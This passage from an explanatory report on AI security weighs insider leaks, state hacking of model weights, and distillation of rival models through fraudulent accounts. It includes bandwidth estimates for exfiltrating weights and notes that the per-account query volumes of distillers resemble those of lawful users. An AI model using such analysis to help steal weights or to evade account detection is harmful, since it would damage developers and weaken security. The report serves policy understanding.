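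- **Google, 2022 and 2023.** An engineer, Linwei Ding, copied thousands of pages of secrets about the company's AI chips and software. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

The leaks from Meta and Mistral were ordinary diversion, since a lawful recipient passed the weights on. Ding's case shows that an insider could remove valuable files for about a year before his employer acted. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading closed model. But the lack of public confirmation is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because NPO Mashinostroyeniya did not notice its intruders for months, and a developer that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

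### From exchanges to laboratories

The DPRK's thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are an uncertain guide to whether laboratories will lose their weights too. An exchange has to send money to strangers quickly and all day, so its systems must allow large transfers. Most of the Binance money left in about 20 minutes. Moving 810 gigabytes of weights in that time would need a steady 5.4 gigabits a second, and a laboratory has little reason to send so much data outside its own systems and those of its cloud providers. A thief could copy the weights more slowly but would have to stay hidden for longer.

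The number of failed attempts is also unknown. Cryptocurrency thefts appear on public ledgers, so TRM's 100 incidents are probably most of the successes, but without a count of failures, nobody can calculate from them how likely an attempt is to succeed, even against an exchange.

The DPRK also has less reason to steal model weights than cryptocurrency. Stolen cryptocurrency pays for fuel and missile parts as soon as the hackers can launder it. Stolen weights would give the DPRK a somewhat better model than it could download for free, and it would still need servers to run it. China would gain much more because its companies already have large numbers of chips. Its hackers have also reached better-defended targets. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary. A US government review concluded that Microsoft, which ran the email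 system, could have prevented the intrusion.

The DPRK's persistence does carry over to model weights. It has kept attacking one kind of target for nearly a decade, and five successes out of 100 made most of the money. Radcliffe reports that Binance was also investigating an engineer's compromised laptop, and AI laboratories could be attacked the same way. A laboratory facing such a persistent state should expect many attempts, and under the earlier formula even a small chance of success per attempt adds up.

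### Distillation

A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

The student model learns only from the answers to the questions asked, so it is not a copy of the original. Its developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. But good answers, especially ones that include the reasoning, are expensive to produce in other ways.

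In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee. In April the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

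The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's accusation. DeepSeek's fullest public answer predates the 2026 claims, including Anthropic's, and concerns only one model's training data. In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, its researchers wrote that the data included web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, but that they had not included such answers deliberately. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, argued that 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to DeepSeek. His objection is weaker for MiniMax and Moonshot, whose totals were larger. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the accusation, and the evidence consists largely of their own records, which outsiders cannot check.

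Export law offers developers little help against false customers. The 2025 rule on weights expressly allowed data centres to offer access to models over the internet, and under BIS's older opinions such access is not an export. Only the June 2026 directive treated it as one, and it is no longer in force. Developers therefore rely on their own terms and staff to detect false customers, much as a machine-tool maker does. Usage volume alone may not identify them, since Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy lawful user might easily match.

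Quantity matters for distillation, as it does for chips. A developer that closes half of the fraudulent accounts may cut the flow of answers by about half, whereas stopping half of all break-ins may not prevent the theft of a model's weights. Closing accounts also raises the rival's costs, even if some stay open. Anthropic presented its findings as an argument for chip controls, because collecting and training on so many answers takes a lot of computing power. But distillation also lets a company build more capable models with the chips it has, and no public measurement shows which effect is larger.
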